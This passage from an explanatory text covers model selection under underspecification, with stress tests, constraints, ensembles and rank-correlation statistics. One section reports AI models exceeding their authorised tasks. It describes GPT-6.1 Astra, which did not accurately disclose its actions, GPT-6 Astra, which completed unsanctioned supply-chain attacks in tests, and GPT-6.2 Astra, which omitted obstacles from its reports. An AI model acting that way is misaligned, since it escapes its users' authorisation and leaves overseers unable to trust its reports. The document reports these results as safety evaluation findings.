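Developers can select models using any requirement they can test, but they waste the training of every model that fails. If one model in 64 is acceptable, a developer will train 64 on average to find the first. A developer who builds the requirement into training may need to train only one.

Vallon and colleagues studied survival after prostate cancer treatment. Five clinicians answered their survey, and after further discussion with a clinical collaborator, they settled on nine features that should only lower predicted survival as they increase. These included age, other illnesses, several measures of the cancer's stage, and the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein measured in the blood. They then trained one decision-tree model with these expectations as constraints and another without them.

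With all 68,345 training patients, both models reached an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survived above one who died, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on more data did not stop the unconstrained model's predictions from rising and falling erratically with the cancer's stage, at stages with many patients as well as those with few.

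Vallon and colleagues also varied the size of the training set from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random training sets at each size. The constrained model did better at 100 and 200 patients, where the clinicians' knowledge made up for the shortage of data. At larger sizes the two models performed about equally well, but their predictions still differed. The difference shrank as the training set grew and then levelled off above zero.

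A constraint of this kind also gives a stronger guarantee than the partial-dependence check, because it holds for every patient and not only on average. But few requirements can be expressed mathematically so easily. For example, there is no simple constraint that makes a model work on a camera the clinic has not bought. A developer could train on altered photographs, but that doesn't guarantee the model will work on the new camera, so the finished model still has to pass the camera test.

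Experts may also recognise a better model without having written down the requirement it meets. Vallon and colleagues asked six clinicians to compare predictions from the constrained and unconstrained models for 36 patients each. For each patient, the clinicians saw two charts, one explaining each model's prediction by the five features that influenced it most, without being told how the models differed. Clinicians were more likely to prefer the constrained model when the two explanations differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of distance between them (p = 0.031). Only one clinician saw each patient, so the experiment could not test whether clinicians would agree with each other.

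### Averaging the models instead of choosing one

A developer might avoid choosing a single model by letting many near-equal models vote. In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso (2025) train models on random subsets of the features, keep those with equivalent performance, and group them by which features drive their predictions. For the vote, they pick models with contrasting explanations that also respond differently to altered test data. If a few features become unreliable after deployment, the models that do not use them can outvote the rest. They report AUC gains of 0.20 or more in the best cases, on problems where a large share of the possible models performs well.

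Majority voting helps when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right on 80% of stressed photographs and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90%. But if 60% of the models share a fault, such as reliance on ink, they will outvote the 40% that selection with an ink test would have kept.

The vote is also a new model, so it can fail a test that all its members pass. Suppose all three members are right on 55% of the photographs, and exactly one is right on each of the others, with each member right on a third of those. Each member then scores 70% and passes a 70% threshold, but the majority is right on only 55%. Averaging does preserve some other requirements. If every member's predicted survival falls as the cancer's stage increases, the average prediction falls too. To get the benefits of both selection and averaging, a developer can average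 only the acceptable models and then test the result.

Zuin and Veloso also use disagreement among the members as a warning that new data may differ from the training data. This gives a hospital information about individual patients that a single selected model would not. Agreement is less reassuring, because models with the same fault can give the same wrong answer.

### What the requirements cost in validation accuracy

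D'Amour and colleagues suggest that making models meet such requirements need not reduce their validation performance. In one sense this follows from the definitions, because every acceptable model belongs to F* and so scores at most the tolerance ε below the best on validation. Experiments still have to show that an acceptable model exists and that a practical procedure can find one.

The prostate-cancer study supports the claim for nine requirements at once. As a check, Vallon and colleagues also imposed constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge, and performance fell. If it had not fallen, the equal AUCs might have meant only that the measure was too insensitive to detect a change. However, two AUCs that both round to 0.77 can differ by almost 0.01, and AUC measures only the ranking of patients, so it would not reveal survival estimates that are all too high. The result also comes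 from a single case study, whose patients seem to have been somewhat healthier than those in the full database. The kidney-injury model without timestamps also kept its validation score, but it has no stress-test result, so it is not evidence that a model can meet the requirement without losing performance.

The claim fails under a structural conflict, such as the one in the simulation with shapes and colours. No choice of seed or training method can prevent the loss of validation accuracy there while the validation data stay the same. The claim can also fail when several requirements each leave accuracy unchanged on their own but lower it together. In the example with ink and rulers, a model could ignore either clue without losing accuracy, because the other supplied the same information, but ignoring both would lower its accuracy. A developer who tests one requirement at a time would miss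 this.

A mistaken requirement can also make a model worse, as the constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge did. When the validation score drops after a constraint is added, the constraint may have removed a shortcut that would fail in use, or it may have removed a real relationship between a feature and the label. The developer cannot tell which from the validation score alone, and needs data from the intended use or an understanding of why the feature predicts the label.

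### When there is only one candidate

Companies that build the largest models cannot train 50 finished versions and discard 49. With a single candidate, the acceptable set contains either that model or nothing, so the test cannot be used to rank candidates. The company must decide whether to release the model, restrict its use, or train it further. One failure also reveals very little about the pipeline, because it is compatible with a pass rate of up to 95% by the calculation used above for 50 models.

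In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human supervision, after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond the task that users had authorised, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

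Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised action. An average of the two might have favoured release, but the company treated the limits on unauthorised action as a requirement. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name. Without knowing the tests and thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether it had to reach a fixed score or match its predecessor.

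Results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, show how much a verdict on one candidate can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

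If a company allowed a rate of at most 10% for such violations on each test, each model would pass one test and fail the other, so no model would be acceptable. The two tests use different tasks, and the institute ran its own without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have recognised the simulation. The tests may therefore measure different parts of the requirement to stay within scope. This gives the company a reason to require both, since a model that passes only OpenAI's test can still break the rule in the institute's tasks.

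A company can limit who uses a model and for what, without changing the model itself, and then require safeguards that would be impractical for the public. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, at the "Critical" level of its own risk scale and restricted access to it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that access went at first to selected security firms and other trusted defenders, with continuous monitoring for misbehaviour. In one test the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, or about 7 violations in 10,000 attempts instead of 551. Even a single violation may be serious, however, when a model can break into computer systems.

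Further training produces another candidate model, usually from a changed pipeline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Shortly before scrapping that model, the company had paused training of its most capable systems, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The release suggests that one model can meet all of OpenAI's requirements, if the company kept them as strict as before, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Accurate reporting was one of the requirements that GPT-6.1 had failed.

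## Experiments comparing validation rank with stress-test rank

A company with only one candidate model cannot learn whether the validation score would have picked the right model from a batch. Researchers who work with smaller models can train dozens of versions, rank them by validation score and by stress-test score, and compare the rankings. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and 2020. Their models are now old, but the method still applies to any pipeline that a developer can run many times.

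### The retraining protocol

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues retrain one pipeline several times with a small change each time, usually only a new seed. They confirm that the models have nearly equal validation scores, then run the same stress tests on all of them. Changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models with nearly equal scores, so the method can show that a pipeline leaves some behaviour undetermined but not how much. The researchers expect that varying other choices, such as the optimizer or batch size, would reveal far more undetermined behaviour.

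When the stress-test scores differ, the researchers examine how large the variation is, whether validation scores predict it, and whether it is systematic. They judge its size by comparing the spread with that of the validation scores, or with the differences between quite different types of model. They check whether validation scores predict it by computing Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores. A high correlation would mean that they had set the tolerance too generously and that the small differences in validation score were informative.

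They also need to show that the variation is systematic, because even equally good models get different scores on a finite test when they err on different examples. One way is a permutation test, which randomly redistributes the errors among the models many times and counts how often the scores spread as widely as the real ones. If that happens in only 2 of 1,000 reshuffles (p = 0.002), some models are probably better than others at the test.

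### Photographs of everyday objects

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, each with a different seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of one pretrained network, Big Transfer (BiT), which is larger and had already been trained on 300 million other images. These copies differed in the seed and in how the new weights were initialised.

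The first stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation and blur to the ImageNet validation photographs, here at the strongest level. The second, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 mean | Standard deviation | BiT mean | Standard deviation |
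|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the originals. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the models scored between 17.3% and 22.1%, and the best of the 50 probably scored around 25%. That is a large gain from changing only the seed, but a model that mislabels three photographs in four would fail almost any threshold. The spread matters more for BiT, most of whose models scored between roughly 42% and 50% on low-contrast images. Changing the brightness affected both networks' scores much more evenly across models.

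Validation accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on each corruption, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was somewhat higher, at 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). The BiT correlation is hard to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect the three ways of initialising the new weights, since a method that improved accuracy on both tests would create a correlation that changing the seed alone would not.

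The permutation test suggests that the differences on ObjectNet are real, with p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and a value that rounds to zero for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the spread was about what random errors would produce (p = 0.203 and 0.474). D'Amour and colleagues report that two ResNet-50 models give different labels to 51% of ObjectNet photographs but 16% of ImageNet ones. This is weaker evidence, because the models make about three times as many errors on ObjectNet, and more errors create more chances to disagree.

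### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, typically with a linear model. Some variants are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which of them affects the trait, so researchers often group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye by choosing different variants from the clusters. One score used the standard selection rule of PLINK, a popular genetics program.

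The study trained and validated the scores on British participants, then tested them on participants it classed as "non-British". All 1,000 scores performed about equally well on the British validation data, but their errors varied far more in the non-British group. PLINK's choice did slightly better than the random ones in validation but no better on the stress test.

The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.135, with an interval of 0.070 to 0.20. Because there were so many models, this result shows that the relationship exists but is weak. Choosing the score with the best British result would give a researcher very little assurance about how it would perform for anyone else.

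### Language inference

Models with nearly equal validation scores differed most on language tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs. They changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the validation set, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average.

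The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on shallow rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This rule fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on examples with swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Across all examples that defeat the word-overlap rule, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so many of the models were applying the wrong rule quite consistently.

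The models behaved fairly alike on the five other main categories of HANS. Within the category where their scores varied, they all failed on passive sentences, with no model scoring above 4%. For example, a model given "The senators were helped by the managers" must not conclude that the senators helped the managers. A developer could have found a model that did much better on swapped subjects by trying more seeds, but none of the 100 models would have met a requirement to handle passives.

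McCoy and colleagues did not report a rank correlation, so their experiment shows how large the variation is but not whether validation scores predict it. Later work on the same models suggests that the variation is systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the models that did relatively well on word overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weights with low loss. Models in one basin had learned to use syntax, while those in the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

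D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to BERT's pretraining, the earlier and much more compute-intensive stage in which the model learns from unlabelled text. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% in validation. The rank correlation between validation and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.27.

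They also ran tests that alter ordinary sentence pairs, for instance by adding a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true". Most of the correlations were again small, between −0.07 and 0.18. Correlations were higher for spelling errors (0.40 and 0.43 on two sets of texts) and for one of the two tests with sentences of mismatched length (0.33). Only one of the two sets of texts matches the genres of the training data. Without alterations, accuracy on that set had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with accuracy on the other, so validation rank was a poor guide even to performance on unaltered sentences from other genres.

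The pretraining seed also mattered. An F statistic compares the variation between the five groups of models, each sharing a pretraining seed, with the variation within them, and should be near 1 if the groups do not differ. It was 1.7 for ordinary validation, 5.0 for HANS and 25.1 for spelling errors in the matching genres. A developer who fine-tunes a single downloaded network many times will therefore miss some of the variation.

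The same protocol can measure reliance on gender stereotypes. In one task, models rate how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues had them compare a sentence about a profession with one about a man and one about a woman, then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. Among 100 models with similar accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than earlier researchers had found between different types of model (0.31 to 0.55).

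A higher score on this test means that a model relies more on stereotypes. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. These correlations are weak, so a developer could look for a model that doesn't rely heavily on stereotypes without giving up much accuracy.

### Retinas and skin

The medical experiments used far fewer models. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier ten times, changing only the random initialisation, to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The stress test used 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten AUCs varied more on these images than on the 3,712 images in the standard test set.

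A smaller test set gives noisier scores, so some of that difference was expected. If all ten models were equally good and made independent errors, their scores would spread roughly 3.6 times as widely on 287 images as on 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations with a z-test, which gave p = 0.007. They estimated the uncertainty of each standard deviation with the jackknife, which repeats a calculation with one example left out at a time. The jackknife does not in itself remove the extra spread that comes from a small test set, so the p-value may overstate the evidence that the new camera caused the wider spread.

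A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. This points to a real difference in how they process the new images, though the evidence comes from only one of the 45 pairs of models.

The evidence on skin is weaker. Ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which groups skin by tone and response to sunlight. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much variation small groups would show by chance:

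| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for type IV skin stands out. With four independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. D'Amour and Heller explain that the skin-type labels may also contain mistakes, because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from photographs. The result justifies a larger test, but it does not establish that the seed affects how well the classifier works for people with type IV skin.

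### How much the correlations can establish

A rank correlation is easier to interpret as the chance of making the right choice. Suppose a developer picks two models at random and keeps the one with the higher validation score. If the scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, the chance that this model also does better on the stress test is

1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

which is 50% at ρ = 0 and 100% at ρ = 1. The table applies this formula to some of the results from D'Amour and colleagues.

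| Models | Stress test | Number of models | ρ | 95% interval | Chance of keeping the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic scores | Non-British participants | 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.070 to 0.20 | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 50 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 57% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 30 | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.71 | 66% |
| BERT | HANS | 100 | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 52% |
| BERT | Spelling errors, matching genres | 100 | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 | 64% |
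| BERT | Spelling errors, other genres | 100 | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.58 | 65% |

The correlations for spelling errors and for BiT on ObjectNet are moderate, so a developer with no stress test would do better to follow the validation score than to ignore it. The developer would still pick the worse of two models about one time in three.

Many of the other estimates are imprecise. With 50 models, a correlation near zero has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.28. The ResNet-50 results on corrupted photographs are therefore compatible with no relationship or a modest one in either direction. Even if the true correlation were 0.3, an experiment with 50 models would produce an interval that includes zero more than 40% of the time, so such an interval does not show that the two scores are independent. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take nearly 400 models. With ten models, as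 in the medical experiments, it would be about plus or minus 0.63, which is too wide to be of much use.

The BERT intervals are probably too narrow. Their width is about right for 100 independent models, but these models came in five groups of 20, each sharing a pretrained network, and the groups differed clearly on most of the tests. For questions about pretraining, the effective sample size is closer to five.

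### Repeats with more models and newer ones

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the ImageNet comparison on a larger scale. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and tested each on the ordinary validation set and on three shifted ones: ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on each shifted set, so the correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the relationship was statistically significant but too weak to help anyone choose a model. The ObjectNet result is lower than both earlier estimates, though it falls within the wide interval for ResNet-50 and below only the one for BiT.

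Jordan also estimated how much the models would differ on an unlimited supply of test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.179 for ObjectNet, 0.181 for ImageNet-R and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch. The models differ more on shifted images, but these differences are small next to the 2.4 points on pixelated photographs. Even with a perfect test, a developer who chose the best of 50 models would gain only about half a point on ImageNet-Sketch. Before paying for many training runs, a developer should use a few to measure the spread on the relevant stress test.

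Comparable experiments with newer language models are harder to find. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. It says the effect of seeds on bias and other behavioural measures is largely unexplored, and uses three seeds itself.

The protocol's starting condition, near-equal validation scores, does not always hold. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports fine-tuning models with five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. On three of the tasks, the variance in ordinary accuracy was between about 12 and 18, a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points. With differences that large, a developer may be able to reject some seeds on validation alone and stress-test only the rest.

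*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiments. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples from MNLI or from SNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs. At several checkpoints, they measured accuracy on the collection they had trained on and on seven others, including HANS. Ordinary accuracy tracked accuracy on the other collections "at least to some extent". The checkpoints include early, poorly trained versions as well as late ones, so this result does not show whether validation rank predicts stress-test rank among models with nearly equal validation accuracy. The study mainly tested whether models that do well on one shifted test also do well on another, and found no consistent pattern.

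Their final scores do allow a small comparison of near-equal models. They trained each model three times and kept the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy from each run. The largest OLMo2 model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 128 examples from SNLI. Its ordinary accuracy was 98.0 ± 0.1%, but it scored 84.1 ± 5.1% on MNLI and 60.7 ± 5.8% on SciTail, a collection of science questions. The largest OPT model scored 96.1 ± 0.1% on SNLI and 58.8 ± 5.6% on HANS. Near-equal versions of these much larger models still differed widely under a shift, at least when trained on so few examples. Three runs are too few to tell whether the one with the best validation score also tended to do best on the other collections.

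## Why the rankings diverge among near-equal models and agree across very different ones

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found that accuracy on shifted data usually tracked ordinary accuracy closely. They suggest that where this pattern holds, a developer who wants the best model for the shifted data can pick the one with the best ordinary score. The weak correlations among retrained copies are mostly compatible with this finding, because the strength of a correlation depends on how much the models differ. Some pipelines, however, produce a negative correlation, which needs a different explanation.

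### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained models on one distribution, then tested each on held-out data from that distribution and on a shifted set. The models ranged from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and varied in seed, optimizer, training time and amount of training data. For each pair of test sets, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted set against its accuracy on the held-out data.

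Both axes used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so it stretches the region near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. On this scale, the plotted points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
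|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (computer-drawn objects) | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
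| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy under the shift but largely kept their ranking. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a CIFAR-10 model along the line relating accuracy on the original test data to accuracy on the shifted data, even when the model had learned from only 1% of the training set.

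To explain the trend, Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case with two classes of inputs, which form bell-shaped clouds of spread σ around opposite points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, then moves their centres by β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two accuracies of a linear classifier satisfy

|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

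The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. With α/γ = 0.7, the value used in the simulation, a classifier with 97.7% ordinary accuracy should reach about 92% under the shift, and one with 84.1% should reach about 76%.

This argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. People who design stress tests often do this to a lesser degree. The HANS sentence pairs, for example, target a shortcut that language models tend to take, so the theory gives little reason to expect a line there.

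Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44. Their theory suggests this is because photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, while the noise spreads equally in all of them and so changes the shape of the data's distribution. When they used noise with the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

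Miller and colleagues found no such remedy for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast-cancer patients at several hospitals. The shifted test uses images from a hospital that is absent from the training data and prepares and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but did not remove it.

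### Restriction of range

The ImageNet experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* show both patterns. On average, the BiT copies scored about 10 points higher than the ResNet-50 copies on ImageNet and 26 points higher on ObjectNet, while the standard deviation within each group was half a point or less. Pooling all 80 models would therefore give a Pearson correlation (calculated from scores, not ranks) of more than 0.99. Within the two groups, the rank correlations were only 0.22 and 0.47.

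Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Suppose that each model's scores follow

stress score = a + b × validation score + residual

where the residual is whatever the validation score does not predict. Let σ_V be the standard deviation of the validation scores and σ_e that of the residual, and assume that the two are uncorrelated. The covariance of the two scores is then bσ_V², and the variance of the stress score is b²σ_V² + σ_e². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

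r = bσ_V / √(b²σ_V² + σ_e²)

For illustration, take b = 1 and a residual spread of 2.4 points, which is how much the ResNet-50 copies varied on pixelated photographs.

| Spread of validation scores (points) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

The relationship between the two scores is the same in every row. The top row has the validation spread of the ResNet-50 copies, and the lower rows have spreads closer to that of a mixture of old and new, small and large models. The figures are not estimates for any real collection, since nobody measured b for pixelation here, and different architectures may have larger residuals than copies of one network.

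Even with the nearly perfect linear fits in Miller and colleagues' data, rankings can diverge among near-equal models. Suppose the shifted scores in a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and R² is 0.996. If we ignore the probit scale, the residual has a standard deviation of √0.004 × 10, or about 0.6 points. For a line with a slope of 1, the correlation between validation and shifted scores would be about 0.17 among models whose validation scores have a standard deviation of 0.11 points.

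Miller and colleagues conjecture that for certain shifts, including the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted data to within one percentage point for models trained in the standard way on the original data. Even if they are right, two models with identical validation scores could differ by up to two points on the shifted data. That is a small error for a forecast, but larger than most of the differences between the near-equal models a developer is trying to rank.

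### Noise in the validation scores

The formula treats each validation score as exact. Among near-equal models, however, much of the difference between scores comes from which examples happen to be in the validation set.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied this with medical images. They fine-tuned four types of pretrained network on each of five collections: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. They compared each copy with the most accurate one in its group and counted the two as different only if the 95% confidence intervals of their error rates did not overlap. Only two of the 1,000 models were distinguishable from the best in their group.

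The breast ultrasound collection's validation set is so small that it can distinguish copies of a model only if their error counts differ widely. The best ResNet-50 copy made 4 errors on its 78 images, and another copy would have had to make 17 before their intervals separated.

Copies that did well on the validation set often did poorly on the test set, and vice versa, even though this was an ordinary test set and not a stress test. For two of the collections, noise may not be the only reason. ResNet-50's lowest error on abdominal scans was 0.6% in validation and 5.2% on the test set, and on retinal scans it was 2.0% and 9.1%. These gaps are too large to be chance, so the validation and test images probably differ systematically. Blood cells are a clearer case of noise, because the lowest error was 0.7% on both sets.

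Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing intervals is also a conservative method. They repeated the comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one model gets right and the other wrong. On the abdominal validation scans, this test distinguished the best ConvNeXt copy from 84% of the others. Using the best copy as the reference tends to exaggerate the differences, because its high score is partly luck. When they used the copy on which they had tuned the learning rate, the test distinguished it from only 14% of the others. So some near-equal models do differ in ordinary accuracy, but a validation score is a poor way to identify them.

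Noise in the validation score weakens its correlation with any other score. If σ_V is the models' observed spread in validation accuracy and σ_true is the spread they would show on unlimited validation data, the observed correlation cannot on average exceed σ_true/σ_V. Jordan estimated a true spread of 0.034 points for copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. If ResNet-50 copies are similar, their observed spread of 0.11 points limits the correlation to about 0.3 on average, even if true ordinary accuracy completely determined the stress-test order. Noise in the stress test would lower the correlation further.

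A larger validation set would raise this ceiling but might not help much in choosing a model. Even if measured exactly, the models' validation scores would differ by only a few hundredths of a point, while their scores on pixelated photographs differ by whole points.

### What validation data cannot reward

Some differences between models have no effect on the validation score, however large the validation set. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. One model can label them by the shape of the object and another by the background. If every photograph fits this pattern, both models give the same answers and get the same score. More such photographs will not distinguish the models, but a single picture of a bird on a pavement might.

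Validation scores alone cannot distinguish these two models. To choose between them, the developer must add an assumption, such as that the labels refer to shapes. The right assumption depends on the task. Teney and colleagues note that colour or texture may be a better guide than shape for traffic signs and some medical images. They conclude that ordinary validation cannot select models for shifted data without further assumptions.

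This conclusion is consistent with Miller and colleagues' results, because a linear trend is itself such an assumption. A developer who has seen the trend on several similar shifts has some reason to expect it on the next one, but that reason comes from the earlier shifted tests and could not have come from the validation data alone.

Teney and colleagues also devised a way to find models that validation cannot tell apart. They train several models together and penalise any similarity between their input gradients, which describe how each model's output responds to small changes in the input x:

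L = cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular, which means the models respond to different changes. A second penalty keeps the gradients within the directions in which natural images vary. Without it, the models could satisfy the first penalty by responding to different pixel patterns that never occur in real photographs, and would still behave identically on real ones. In a task of answering questions about images, three models trained this way gave the same answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image.

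The method produces candidates, but the developer still needs shifted data or expert knowledge to choose between them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had similarly argued, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, that a training method meant for unfamiliar data is incomplete without a strategy for selecting a model. When they compared methods on seven datasets, with three ways of selecting models, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods.

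More varied training data can supply the missing information. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes experiments that controlled how much a misleading feature's relationship to the label varied between training environments. Without variation, accuracy on the worst-served group stayed low no matter how many samples the models received. It improved as the variation increased, both for ordinary training and for a method that looks for relationships that hold in every environment. A clinic would therefore probably learn more from photographs taken at several other clinics than from the same number of extra photographs of its own.

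### When a better validation score goes with a worse stress score

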